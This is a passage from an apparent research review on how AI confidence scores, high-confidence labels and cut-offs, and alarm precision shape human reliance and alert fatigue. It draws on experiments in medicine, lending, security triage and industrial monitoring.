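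The experiment could hardly have shown a large advantage for either display, because the researchers picked questions on which both figures fell on the same side of 80%. The two groups therefore received much the same warnings with different labels. A real track record might give better warnings than a model's own score because it comes from observed results, but testing that would require cases where the two figures fall on opposite sides of 80%.

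The gains in accuracy are modest too. The researchers recruited the group without AI separately, so the fairer comparison is with people who saw only the prediction. Compared with that group, accuracy was 3.5 points higher with the confidence score (about two standard errors) and 2.5 points higher with the record on similar cases (about 1.5 standard errors).

Still, people with either display were slightly more accurate than the AI, which was right 80% of the time, whereas Zhang and colleagues' participants never outperformed the AI they used. The people who did better were also nearly as accurate as the AI when working alone, so they probably had more correct answers of their own to use when the confidence figure was low.

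### Percentages, frequencies and corrected numbers

Cao, Liu and Huang (2024) compared percentages with frequencies in *Designing for Appropriate Reliance*. Fifty people without medical training judged 15 photographs of skin marks as cancerous or benign, before and after seeing advice from a neural network that was right on 12 of them. One group saw only the advice. The others also saw the network's confidence as a raw percentage, a calibrated percentage, or a frequency based on the calibrated percentage.

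Only the frequency group switched to the AI's answer more often when the AI's confidence was higher (p < .001). These participants also adjusted their confidence in their own answers more sensibly. When the AI agreed with their wrong answer, their confidence fell by 2.5 points on a 100-point scale, while it rose by 13 points among people who saw no confidence figure. When the AI had disagreed with them and they ended with the right answer, the frequency group's confidence hardly changed, while the calibrated-percentage group's fell by 13 points.

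None of the confidence formats protected people from wrong AI advice. When the AI contradicted a person's correct answer, the person abandoned it in 8 of 18 cases with no confidence figure, 12 of 24 with raw percentages, 14 of 23 with calibrated percentages and 12 of 21 with frequencies. The differences were not significant, and the comparison is rough because the AI made only three errors.

The benefit of frequencies may also have come mostly from how they were worded. For a confidence of 72%, participants read "In 100 samples like this, AI would predict 72 to be benign", followed by a statement that 51 of the 72 would really be benign. But an AI that was 72% confident in each of 100 similar cases would call all 100 benign and be right about 72 times. The wording applies the percentage twice, so confidences of 60% and 90% become 36 and 81 in 100. Participants may have responded to this wider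 gap between unsure and sure recommendations. They did not rate the frequency as easier to understand than the percentages.

Changes in users' confidence are also a poor basis for choosing between formats unless confidence tracks accuracy. In *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026), scheduling experts felt less confident in their decisions when a forecast included its uncertainty, but their confidence was not significantly related to their performance.

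Nizri, Azaria and colleagues (2025), in *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?*, tested whether people act differently when a model's probabilities are accurate. In one experiment, 150 people saw rain forecasts and rated how likely they would be to cancel an outdoor activity. In the other, 175 people played loan officers and saw an estimate of whether each borrower would repay. Each participant judged 20 cases using one of five versions of the model.

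Calibration cut the model's expected calibration error from 0.089 to 0.008 for rain predictions and from 0.064 to 0.006 for loan predictions. Yet people's actions followed the calibrated probabilities about as closely as the uncalibrated ones.

The researchers then adjusted the numbers using prospect theory, an account of risky choice by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. It holds that people give small probabilities too much weight and large ones too little. If p is the stated probability, the weight people give it is

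w(p) = p^γ ÷ (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

The researchers took γ = 0.71 from an international survey. At that value, people treat a 90% chance as about 79% and a 10% chance as about 17%. The correction counteracts this by showing a more extreme number. Under the researchers' approximate formula, a calibrated 80% is shown as 94%, while an exact reversal would give 91%.

In both experiments, people's actions correlated more strongly with these corrected numbers than with the ordinary calibrated ones, though their trust ratings did not differ. Nizri and colleagues see this as an improvement, but they do not report accuracy for each version, so the stronger correlation does not show that people made better decisions. Spreading the numbers out can raise a correlation by itself, since large differences are easier to act on than small ones.

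The corrected figures are also no longer calibrated. An analyst who reads "94% harmless" when the true chance is 80% will think the risk of an intruder is 6% when it is 20%. Exaggeration can help when users rely too little on a good AI. Nizri and colleagues cite a 2022 study by Vodrahalli and colleagues in which overstated confidence improved people's final accuracy. But the same exaggeration would make the AI's mistakes more persuasive, and users who track its accuracy themselves would find that the numbers are wrong.

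### Showing which part is doubtful

A language model's answer can contain several claims, some much more likely to be correct than others, and a single confidence score doesn't show which. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, tested whether more detailed displays of uncertainty help. They gave 192 people eight hard medical questions along with answers from the small version of GPT-4o. Half of the model's answers were wrong. Participants could follow links or search the web before giving their own answers.

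One group saw no uncertainty information. Another saw a bar with one score for the whole answer, and a third saw a diagram with a score for each step of the reasoning. The fourth group saw each word shaded red according to the model's uncertainty about it.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 31.0 |
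| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 21.5 |
| Reasoning steps | 82.0% | 51.9% | 30.1 |
| Individual words | 88.6% | 57.3% | 31.3 |

Shading individual words raised acceptance of both right and wrong answers by about six points. The single score seems to have made people worse at telling right answers from wrong ones, but the groups did not differ significantly in this ability. Accuracy ranged from 62% to 66%, and these differences were not significant either.

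People who saw the scores for reasoning steps agreed with the AI no more often than the group shown no uncertainty, but they clicked links less often (on 32% of questions, compared with 56%) and searched the web less often (25%, compared with 34%). Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have let people judge reliability without outside sources. But these people were no more accurate, so they may only have felt that they had already checked.

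Part of the problem is that the word-level numbers measure how likely the model was to choose each word, not whether the statement is true. A model may give "usually" a low probability because "often" would have fitted equally well, and give a high probability to an incorrect dose. The shading then draws attention to the harmless word. The three displays also used different graphics and methods of estimating uncertainty, so the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the level of detail.

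Highlighting doubtful text does not always help readers, even when it is accurate. In *Hide or Highlight*, Do and Geyer (2025) showed 148 IBM employees short ChatGPT biographies in which about 43% of the facts were wrong, then asked them to judge whether statements were correct. Human reviewers had identified the errors beforehand. Participants judged 78% of statements correctly with the plain text and 66% when the doubtful parts were highlighted, though this difference was not significant. Those who saw text with the errors cut (86%) or replaced with vaguer wording (90%) did significantly better than the highlighting group.

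Cutting doubtful claims works well if the false ones are already known. A real system would also cut some true claims, and an uncertain detail about a login from a second country may be a security analyst's only sign of an intruder.

### When the user already knows what the AI knows

In the skin-cancer experiment, the AI made three errors, and its confidence was highest where users most needed a warning. Its raw confidence was 94% on an image that 86% of participants had classified correctly by themselves, and 82% on one that 74% had classified correctly. On the third error its confidence was only 64%, but a low figure could do little good there because 88% of participants had made the same mistake and had no better answer to return to.

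A calibrated confidence score matches the tool's average accuracy across all the cases that receive that score. The user needs to know how often the tool is right when they hold a particular view of the case, and that rate can differ considerably from the score. Suppose a calibrated tool recommends dismissing 200 alerts, half with 90% confidence and half with 70%.

| Tool's confidence | Analyst's own view | Alerts | Actually harmless |
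|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | Not suspicious | 80 | 79 (99%) |
| 90% | Suspicious | 20 | 11 (55%) |
| 70% | Not suspicious | 10 | 7 (70%) |
| 70% | Suspicious | 90 | 63 (70%) |

The tool gives 70% confidence when a login comes from a new country. The analyst is suspicious for the same reason, so the suspicion adds nothing to the tool's estimate. When the tool gives 90% and the analyst is still suspicious, the analyst has usually noticed something missing from the tool's data, perhaps that the employee is on leave. A suspicious analyst should therefore trust the 70% recommendations more than the 90% ones, even though both figures are perfectly calibrated, but few people would learn this from experience.

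In a 2023 paper on human-aligned calibration, Nina Corvelo Benz and Manuel Gomez Rodriguez showed that with ordinary calibrated scores, the best possible policy sometimes requires more trust in a prediction with lower confidence. They proposed a condition called alignment to fix this. In the example, alignment would mean that the share of alerts that are harmless never falls as either the tool's or the analyst's own confidence that an alert is harmless rises. When alignment holds, there is always a best policy in which trust rises with the displayed number, as users expect.

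One way to achieve alignment is multicalibration, which here means making the scores accurate at each level of the user's own confidence. The tool would ask for the analyst's first impression and, if the analyst was suspicious, display 55% instead of 90%. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez tested the idea on data from four tasks in which people made decisions with a classifier's help. The results suggested that better alignment may lead to better decisions.

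In a working security centre, the method would require analysts to record a first impression of many alerts, which takes time and may anchor their later judgement. They would also need to understand that the displayed figure already includes their suspicion. An analyst who saw 55% and lowered it again for the same reason would count that evidence twice.

Users can also give the AI's information too little weight. In an interview published by MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy, a researcher describes an experiment in which an AI outperformed about three-quarters of radiologists. Radiologists who saw the AI's assessments moved their own closer to them, but were no more accurate on average. The researcher thinks radiologists learn to weigh their own reading of an X-ray appropriately but neglect the AI's. A clearer display might help the radiologists, but the analyst in the example needs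 a different number.

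## How large a share of outputs is marked high confidence

Many interfaces reduce a probability to a label. The designer picks a cut-off, say 90%, and the tool marks every output that scores above it as "high confidence". The same scores can produce a handful of these labels or hundreds, depending on the cut-off.

The number of high-confidence alerts a person sees depends on how many outputs the tool shows and what share of them it marks as high-confidence. The label's precision, which is the share of marked outputs that are right, is a separate quantity. An analyst who sees 20 high-confidence alerts in a day could be seeing 20 out of 25 outputs or 20 out of 2,000, and in either case the labels could be right 99% or 60% of the time.

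### What a cut-off does

Suppose a tool produces 1,000 outputs, of which 800 are right, and the designer is choosing between a loose cut-off and a strict one.

| Cut-off | Marked "high" | Right among the marked | Right among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loose | 900 | 750 (83%) | 50 of 100 (50%) |
| Strict | 400 | 380 (95%) | 420 of 600 (70%) |

An analyst who accepts every output marked "high" and checks the rest will accept 150 errors and make 100 checks under the loose cut-off, but accept 20 errors and make 600 checks under the strict one. If the checks catch every mistake, the analyst will be right on 85% of outputs under the loose cut-off and 98% under the strict one.

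The better cut-off depends on how long each check takes and how many checks the team has time for. The strict cut-off requires 500 extra checks to catch 130 more errors, or about one error for every four checks. If checks catch only half of those errors, that falls to about one for every eight. Even then, using the earlier figure of 600 minutes of extra work for each accepted error, the strict cut-off would save time overall as long as a check took less than 78 minutes. But a team may not have time for 600 checks, and if analysts skip most of them, three in ten of the skipped outputs will be wrong.

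The loose label carries little information about any one case. Before seeing it, the analyst could expect an output to be right 80% of the time, and afterwards 83%. If s is the share of outputs that the tool marks, then

precision − overall accuracy = s′ × (precision − accuracy of the unmarked outputs), where s′ = 1 − s

As the share of outputs marked high confidence approaches 100%, the label adds almost no information, however good the underlying scores are. Precision, the fraction of marked outputs that are correct, also can't exceed overall accuracy divided by the share of outputs marked. A tool that is right 80% of the time and marks 90% of its outputs can reach a precision of at most 89%.

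Under the loose cut-off, the missing label is the informative signal, because unmarked outputs are wrong half the time. Readers may well overlook this, since people tend to treat plain statements as confident. Marking the 100 doubtful outputs and leaving the other 900 plain would probably be better.

Average confidence does not reveal any of this. If the tool printed each group's accuracy instead of a label, it would show 83% and 50% under the loose cut-off, or 95% and 70% under the strict one. Both pairs are perfectly calibrated, and both average 80%.

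*Just Ask Jev* (2026) gives an example of a stricter cut-off. Jev is a model trained to make calibrated yes-or-no judgements, and it can flag misbehaviour by other AI systems. Keeping only the more confident half of its decisions raised its median accuracy across benchmarks from 79.3% to 93.3%. However, its probabilities were much better calibrated across all benchmarks combined (a calibration error of 0.047) than within a typical one (0.168). A security tool with the same weakness might show analysts the same "high" label for suspicious logins, where it is right 95% of the time, and for suspicious files, where it is right 80% of the time.

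The share of outputs marked high confidence can rise because a designer loosens the cut-off, because the model becomes overconfident, or because the model improves. An accurate and well-calibrated model is usually close to certain, so a large share is not necessarily a fault. An analyst who sees the share rise can't tell which of these has happened without a record of how often the marked outputs were right.

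### Experiments that moved the cut-off

Dreyfuss and Hoong (2025), in *Calibrated Coarsening*, came closest to testing cut-offs directly. In autumn 2024 they asked 149 loan specialists to approve or deny simplified versions of real loan applications. The specialists made some decisions without AI help and some after seeing an AI model's raw score for the chance of repayment. For others, they were told only whether that score was above 30%, 50% or 70%.

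Specialists made more accurate decisions with the label at a 50% cut-off than at 30% or 70%. Their accuracy with the 50% label was 4 percentage points higher than with the raw score and 6 points higher than without AI, and they decided about 7% faster than with the raw score.

People can decide better with less information. Suppose the correct policy is to approve any loan with a better than even chance of repayment, but a specialist who gives the AI too little weight approves only when the score reaches 65%. The specialist would wrongly deny a loan with a score of 58%. If the AI instead shows only "above 50%", the specialist can't tell a 58% loan from a 90% one. If loans with that label have an average repayment chance of 78%, the specialist approves them all, including those between 50% and 65%.

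In Dreyfuss and Hoong's theory, the best cut-off is roughly the score at which someone who knew only the AI's score would change their decision. That point depends on how bad each mistake is. If dismissing a real intruder is 19 times as bad as a wasted investigation, an analyst who knows only the score should dismiss an alert only when it is at least 95% likely to be harmless. A cut-off of 80% would then be misleading, even if 80% sounds high, and a cut-off of 99% would send too many harmless alerts for investigation.

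The result may not apply to confidence labels. The loan labels described the chance of repayment, so "no" could mean either a doubtful case or a near-certain default. The specialists also had no useful information beyond what the AI had taken into account, so following its recommendation was the best policy. A security analyst who knows that an employee is on leave has such information, and needs to know whether the tool's confidence was close to certainty or just above the threshold.

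In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) studied people who could look things up. In July 2024, 1,501 participants each judged 30 factual statements, with GPT-4o giving a calibrated probability that each statement was true. They spent about 40% less time on a statement when the AI was certain it was true than when the AI put the chance at 50%, but they still gave confident assessments too little weight. Whenever the AI put the chance below 33% or above 69%, participants were less accurate than they would have been by following it.

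In a second experiment, people who saw only three levels of AI assessment did about as well as people who saw the full score. The levels appeared as probabilities, so the experiment did not test coloured bands. Agarwal and colleagues also tested a policy in which the AI alone decided the confident cases and people judged only the uncertain ones. This policy performed best, but was barely better than giving people the same uncertain cases with no AI assessment.

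The policy changed the mix of outputs that people saw, so it is relevant to the question of frequency. Agarwal and colleagues had used the first experiment to predict the accuracy of five policies, assuming that people respond to a given probability the same way whatever else the AI has shown them. All five predictions came within 1.6 points of the results, which is mild evidence that the mix does not have a strong effect. But participants judged only eight statements under each policy, and under the policies with automation, some of the overall accuracy came from cases that no person judged.

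### Raising average confidence without raising accuracy

Li, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Overconfident and Unconfident AI Hinder Human-AI Collaboration*, varied how confident an AI appeared while keeping its accuracy at 70%. Participants identified whether photographs came from New York, Chicago or San Francisco. They gave a first answer, saw the AI's scripted answer with a percentage and a pointer on a coloured bar, and then gave a final answer. People working alone got 65.1% of these photographs right.

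The first experiment had 126 participants in three groups of 42. The AI's stated confidence averaged 60% in one group, 70% in another and 80% in the third, and individual figures were within 15 points of the average. Participants practised on 10 photographs, answered a questionnaire, and then judged 30 more photographs. They never learned which answers were right.

Li and colleagues define adoption as the percentage of tasks in which a participant switched to the AI's answer. Misuse is the percentage in which a participant switched to a wrong AI answer, and disuse is the percentage in which a participant did not switch to a correct one.

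| Average stated confidence | Adoption | Misuse | Disuse | Gain in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 40.5% | 29.6% | 83.3% | 6.5 |
| 70% | 57.0% | 28.2% | 73.0% | 11.9 |
| 80% | 69.6% | 41.3% | 73.2% | 7.2 |

Compared with the 70% group, overstated confidence raised misuse by 13 points and understated confidence raised disuse by 10 points. Each reduced the accuracy gain by about five points, and all these differences were statistically significant.

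The percentages can't all be shares of the same set of tasks. If people in the 70% group switched on 27% of right outputs and 28% of wrong ones, as the figures suggest, they could not have switched on 57% of all tasks. The adoption rate presumably covers only cases where the AI disagreed with the participant's first answer, while the disuse rate seems to include right outputs that matched that answer, leaving nothing to switch to. That would explain why the disuse rate exceeds 70% even for the best group.

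The AI was right on 21 of the 30 photographs. On those 21, the average participant switched to its answer 5.7 times when its stated confidence was accurate, averaging 70%, and 3.5 times when it was understated, averaging 60%. If participants' first answers were right about 65% of the time, they had roughly seven mistakes to correct, and understated confidence left about two more of them uncorrected. Overstated confidence produced 5.6 such switches, no more than accurate confidence did. The extra switches it caused seem to have been mostly to wrong answers, although differences in how often the groups initially agreed with the AI could be hiding some benefit.

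When asked whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, only 28.6% of participants in the 60% group and 26.2% in the 80% group chose correctly, slightly worse than guessing. Most wrongly thought it was well calibrated. Without feedback, they had little to judge by except their own answers. Trust ratings did not differ significantly between the groups.

Li and colleagues ran a second experiment with another 126 people. They told participants before the practice round whether the AI was underconfident, well calibrated or overconfident, gave feedback on each practice photograph, and reported the AI's accuracy at the end of the round. About three-quarters of participants now identified the miscalibration.

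This information reduced misuse of the overconfident AI from 41.3% to 31.6%, but raised disuse from 73.2% to 80.4%. Adoption fell from 69.6% to 46.1%. Accuracy rose by 8.0 points with the information and 7.2 points without it, a difference that was not significant. Participants had become more sceptical of all the AI's answers, including the right ones.

When participants learned that an AI was underconfident, their disuse rate hardly changed (80.3%, compared with 83.3%) and their trust in its predictions fell, even though they should have followed it more because it was more accurate than its figures suggested. They seem to have treated miscalibration as a general defect instead of correcting for its direction. Participants with a well-calibrated AI behaved about the same with or without the extra information. The comparison between the two experiments is somewhat weaker than those within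 each, because the researchers did not randomly assign people to the experiments.

Li and colleagues varied average confidence, not the frequency of high-confidence alerts. The two are related, since raising every confidence score by 10 points would push more outputs over any fixed cut-off. But participants saw percentages with no "high" label, and the spread of scores was the same in each group. The experiment therefore shows that inflated scores can increase over-reliance, but not that people grow careless from repeatedly seeing the word "high".

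### When overstated confidence helps

If users give good advice too little weight, a tool could correct for this by exaggerating its confidence. Vodrahalli, Gerstenberg and Zou (2022) tested this idea in *Uncalibrated Models Can Improve Human-AI Collaboration* on four tasks: dating paintings, recognising cities, spotting sarcasm and estimating incomes from census data. The "AI" advice was the average answer of people who had done the tasks earlier. It was right on 78% to 90% of questions, compared with 64% to 73% for a typical person.

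In the first round, participants changed their response after only about half the advice, even by a small amount. The researchers trained a model to predict when people would respond and by how much, then used it to search for the adjustment to the stated confidence that would most improve final answers. If A is the AI's original confidence on a log-odds scale, where zero means 50%, the adjusted strength was

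α × |A| + β

in favour of the same answer. Here α stretches the differences between sure and unsure advice, and β sets a minimum. With β = 1, for example, the tool would never show less than 73% confidence in its answer. The best adjustment turned out to have a large minimum, so even doubtful advice looked fairly sure.

Vodrahalli and colleagues then randomly gave new participants either the original or the exaggerated figures. Among British participants, the exaggerated figures improved final accuracy by 8.5 points for paintings and 1.7 points for cities. The improvement was statistically significant across the American and British samples combined (p = 0.009). The improvement was largest on the tasks where the advice was most accurate.

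These results are compatible with the harm that Li and colleagues found. By the same arithmetic as for hedges, overstating confidence in advice that is right 90% of the time helps overall unless the acceptance rate for wrong outputs rises more than nine times as much as the rate for right ones. For advice that is right 70% of the time, the threshold is about 2.3 times. The photograph AI was also only slightly more accurate than its users, so they had less to gain from deferring to it.

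Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave the AI's predictions too little weight and treated them as independent of their own reading when the two overlapped. Exaggerating the AI's confidence might offset the first mistake, but it would not correct the second, and could make it worse where the radiologist and the AI had both misread the same shadow.

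The strongest reason not to exaggerate the AI's confidence is still that users may find out. Vodrahalli and colleagues gave no feedback on individual questions and assumed that people would respond in the same way throughout. They acknowledge that they did not test experts or study how users adapt over time, and that the method is not suitable for practical use. The second photograph experiment gives some idea of how users might react, since adoption fell by 23 points once people knew the AI was overconfident, even though its answers were as good as before.

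### Does frequency matter by itself?

Malamas and Koutras suggested that long runs of high-confidence outputs lead people to accept them hastily, while varied confidence makes people more careful. A few studies come close to testing this, but no experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to have changed the share of "high" labels on the same cases and counted how many correct and incorrect outputs people accepted.

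In an appendix, Vodrahalli and colleagues report a small test of the extreme case, in which every output has the same high confidence. They split 100 people among four versions of the painting advice.

| Confidence shown | Accuracy before advice | Accuracy after advice |
|---|---|---|
| Original figures | 69.0% | 79.2% |
| Exaggerated figures | 69.9% | 82.7% |
| The same moderate figure every time | 63.2% | 79.8% |
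| The same high figure every time | 70.3% | 81.5% |

Constant high confidence did no visible harm. After adjustment for people's first answers, it improved accuracy by 29.1 points, about as much as the exaggerated figures (28.5) and more than the original ones (19.0). But each group had only about 25 people, and the test lasted only 32 questions. The advice was also right on 90% of the paintings, so anyone who accepted all of it would have outscored every group, and the test could hardly have revealed any harm from accepting too much of it.

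*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) varied the share of near-certain outputs on a larger scale. In the study, 300 novices estimated the probability that images of white blood cells showed a cancerous type. After each estimate, they saw the prediction of a neural network that was 94% accurate. One group saw the network's original probabilities, which were too cautious given its accuracy. Another saw corrected probabilities, more than 80% of which were at most 10% or at least 90%. A third group saw only the predicted category.

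When the novices later worked without AI, only those who had seen the cautious probabilities were better calibrated. Their calibration error, on a scale where zero is perfect, fell from 0.063 to 0.041. The group that had mostly seen near-certain probabilities improved no more than the group that had seen none. Accuracy rose by three or four points in every group.

The cautious figures made people's estimates less extreme overall, which helped novices who had started out overconfident, without helping people learn which cells were difficult. This suggests that consistently high confidence from the tool, even when justified, does not reduce users' own overconfidence. But participants always gave their estimate before seeing the network's and could not revise it, so the experiment did not measure whether they would accept the network's estimates.

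Evidence also suggests that the share of confident outputs explains only part of how well people use AI advice. In *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025), people guessed the colour of a card drawn from a pile they could partly see, then revised their guess after seeing a calibrated AI's confidence. Three groups of about 100 people saw the same set of confidence figures, but in one group the researchers biased the visible cards so that they misled people in the same direction as the AI's figure. After a poor first guess, people in this group were at least 15 percentage points less likely to end up with the best one. Since the confidence figures were the same across groups, the difference came from whether the AI's figure added information that people couldn't get from their own cards.

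To isolate the effect of frequency, a test would have to keep the "high" label equally precise in both conditions. If a researcher only loosens the cut-off, precision falls, and people might accept more errors simply because more errors carry the label. Suppose 800 of 1,000 outputs are right. One group could see 400 marked "high", of which 380 are right, while the other sees 700 marked "high", of which 665 are right. Precision is 95% in both groups, so analysts in each have equal reason to believe any one label. The unmarked outputs would differ (70% right in the first group, 45% in the second), so the comparison should use only marked outputs, and ideally the same ones. If people accepted more of the wrong ones when labels were common, that would be an effect of frequency itself.

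## Alert volume and false alarms

Malamas and Koutras reported that people accepted recommendations more automatically when most of the recommendations carried high confidence. Alarm research, which is decades older, mostly describes the opposite reaction. People who get frequent warnings that are mostly false respond slowly, respond to only some of them, or stop responding, which alarm researchers call the cry-wolf effect. Hospital researchers use a looser term, alert fatigue, when people who receive many alerts tend to dismiss them.

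### Acting on alarms and relying on silence

A person can depend on an alarm by acting when it sounds, which Meyer called compliance, and by feeling safe when it doesn't, which Meyer called reliance. Meyer proposed this distinction in *Effects of warning validity and proximity on responses to warnings* (2001), after an experiment with students in a simulated production plant, and developed it in *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings* (2004). Because "reliance" usually means following any output, "reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second response.

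A triage tool requires both. A recommendation to escalate is an alarm, and following it creates work. A recommendation to dismiss acts more like silence, even when it is given with high confidence, because an analyst who accepts it stops investigating.

Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler (2012) explain in *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance* that an ideal user's compliance would depend only on the precision of the alerts, and their reliance on silence only on how often silence means safety.

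### Why most alerts can be false

Suppose a detector examines 10,000 events, 100 of them malicious, and the security team can choose between two settings. The sensitive setting detects 90% of attacks and wrongly flags 5% of harmless events. The strict setting detects 70% and wrongly flags 0.5%.

| Setting | Attacks detected | Attacks missed | False alarms | Alerts | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
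| Sensitive | 90 | 10 | 495 | 585 | 15% |
| Strict | 70 | 30 | about 50 | about 120 | 59% |

A detector that clears 95% of harmless events sounds accurate, but here harmless events outnumber attacks 99 to 1. If r is the share of events that are malicious, h the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then

precision = r·h ÷ (r·h + (1 − r)·f)

To reach 90% precision while detecting 90 attacks, the detector could flag only 10 of the 9,900 harmless events, a false-positive rate of 0.1%. If only one event in 10,000 were malicious, precision at the strict setting would fall from 59% to about 1.4%. Getty, Swets and colleagues (1995) note in *System Operator Response to Warnings of Danger* that even very sensitive detectors with very strict thresholds often have low precision.

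The sensitive setting catches 20 more attacks but raises about 445 more false alarms, or 22 for each extra attack. That could be a good trade-off if analysts investigated every alert.

### Matching the response to the odds

People often don't investigate every alert. Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995), in *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted them with alarms that were true 25%, 50% or 75% of the time. About 90% of the students responded roughly as often as the alarms were true, a pattern called probability matching. The other 10% or so followed an all-or-none strategy.

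If people have no way to tell true alarms from false ones, matching their response rate to the share of alarms that are true lowers accuracy, just as accepting a random 80% of a tool's recommendations does. Unless one kind of mistake is worse than the other, they would do better to respond to every alarm when most are true and to none when most are false.

Matching could also reverse the choice between the two detector settings. Suppose analysts can't tell the alerts apart and investigate a share of them equal to the precision. At the sensitive setting, they would open 90 alerts and find about 14 attacks. At the strict setting, they would open 70 and find about 41, even though the detector misses three times as many attacks there. Analysts would find more attacks at the sensitive setting only if they investigated more than 46% of its alerts. Real alerts contain details that help analysts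 choose, so the difference would probably be smaller.

Experiments disagree about how much people discount unreliable warnings. The students in Meyer's experiment adjusted only partly to the warnings' validity and kept responding to worthless ones throughout, which were hardest to ignore when built into the display the students were judging. In *Use of warnings in an attentionally demanding detection task* (2001), participants tended to ignore cues with low validity and use only the highly valid ones.

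### False alarms can lead to more checking

A person who distrusts an alarm can also check it. In *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance* (2006; journal version 2007), Dixon, Wickens and McCarley asked 32 students to keep a drifting target centred with a joystick while watching a hard-to-read gauge for failures. Half of the 80 experimental trials contained a failure. One group had no alarm, and the others had one that was perfect, prone to false alarms or prone to misses. The researchers told the groups with imperfect alarms which kind of error to expect.

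| Alarm | Alerts in 80 trials | Precision | Response time to real failures | Sensitivity (d′) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s | 3.03 |
| Perfect | 40 | 100% | 0.41 s | 3.20 |
| Prone to false alarms | 72 | 56% | 1.69 s | 2.04 |
| Prone to misses | 8 | 100% | 0.37 s | 2.61 |

For groups with an alarm, response times include only failures that set off the alarm. Sensitivity measures how well people distinguished failures from normal operation, and a score of zero means they did no better than guessing.

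Students with the false-alarm-prone system did worse than those with no alarm. They reported a failure after 93% of true alarms and 35% of false ones, so they were not simply ignoring the alarms and could often tell true ones from false ones. Dixon and colleagues conclude from the students' slow responses that they were double-checking the gauge.

False alarms also made the students rely less on the alarm's silence. This alarm never missed a failure, so they could safely have concentrated on the joystick whenever it was quiet. Yet their average tracking error before any failure or alarm was 243, compared with 98 to 131 in the unaided and perfect-alarm groups. The miss-prone system also reduced reliance on silence, which was appropriate because silence could mean a missed failure, but it did not measurably affect responses to its alarms.

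Even if people notice false alarms more easily than misses, that alone doesn't seem to explain why false alarms make them distrust the whole system. Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler tested this by making both kinds of error equally visible. Their 60 students looked for a digit in blurred images after seeing a red "threat" or green "no threat" cue, and learned after each image whether they had been right. In two of the groups, green cues were right 90% of the time, but red cues were right 95% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Of these two groups, only the one with the more accurate red cues relied on the green cues.

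In the experiment by Dixon and colleagues, the false-alarm-prone system sounded 72 times and the miss-prone system 8 times, so some of the disruption could have come from interruptions rather than errors. They suggest equalising the number of interruptions to test this.

### Alarms that show likelihood

One response to the cry-wolf effect is to use graded alarms, or likelihood alarms, which might show amber when a fault is possible and red when it is probable. Sorkin, Kantowitz and Kantowitz tested the idea in 1988, using colours or synthetic speech to convey how likely a signal was while participants also performed a tracking task. According to Wiczorek and Manzey (2014), in *Supporting Attention Allocation in Multitask Environments*, only four people took part, and graded alarms outperformed two-state ones only under heavy workload.

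Wiczorek and Manzey ran a larger experiment with 60 people in a simulated chemical plant. Participants calculated and placed orders for chemicals while an automated system inspected a container every eight seconds. They earned 1.5 points for each correct order and lost 2 for each wrong decision about a container. Half had a two-state system (green or red), and half had a graded one (green, amber or red). Some participants in each half could open a picture that showed for certain whether the container was faulty. In a practice round, everyone received feedback on their errors and could learn how reliable the alerts were.

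Both systems issued the same number of alerts. In 100 inspections, the graded system gave 52 amber warnings and 16 red alarms, 14 of which were true.

| Response to alerts | Two-state red | Graded amber | Graded red |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repaired the container, with no way to check | 67% | 31% | 99% |
| Checked first, when possible | 92% | 92% | 37% |
| Repaired without checking, when possible | 1% | 1% | 63% |

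When participants couldn't check the containers, they made fewer wrong decisions with graded alarms. When they could check, both groups were equally accurate, but the group with graded alarms completed more orders because they no longer checked everything. The number of alerts was the same, so the benefit came from telling people which ones to take seriously.

Wiczorek and Manzey point out that the cry-wolf effect had moved from the alarms to the warnings. Participants who could not check acted on nearly every red alarm, including the false ones. That was sensible when 14 of 16 were true, but it would have become over-reliance if the red alarms had later grown less precise and nobody had noticed.

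Adding stages to a graded alarm may help further. In *Benefits of Decision-Support by Likelihood versus Binary Alarm Systems*, by Wiczorek, Manzey and Zirk, people made fewer wrong decisions with a four-stage system than with a three-stage or two-state one. However, Wiczorek and Manzey cite a 2009 study in which a graded alarm with a very low threshold for its first stage performed no better than a two-state alarm prone to misses.

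### Alert fatigue in clinics

*Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes two explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people receive too many alerts to separate the useful ones from the rest. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert the more often they see it.

Researchers examined records from 112 primary-care clinicians in and around New York between 2010 and mid-2013. The clinicians' software was rule-based and used no modern AI. It issued about 1.27 million reminders, for example that a vaccine was due, and 326,000 warnings about drug interactions and allergies. The typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug warnings.

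Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a given reminder for each additional reminder per visit. Acceptance was also 10% lower for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that were repeats, meaning the same reminder to the same clinician about the same patient within a year. The number of patients a clinician saw made no measurable difference.

These results are consistent with overload, but they compare different clinicians, whose patients may differ in ways the records don't capture. One result went against overload, since clinicians who received more drug warnings per visit accepted more reminders, by a factor of 1.91 for each extra warning. Ancker and colleagues suspect an unmeasured cause, such as patients who take many medicines. If they are right, unmeasured differences could also account for part of the 30% drop.

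Ancker and colleagues found little sign of desensitisation. Acceptance peaked early and then declined for only one of six new reminders. That reminder was for flu vaccination in older patients, who were probably more likely to have been vaccinated elsewhere as the season went on. However, they cite an earlier study in which responses to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

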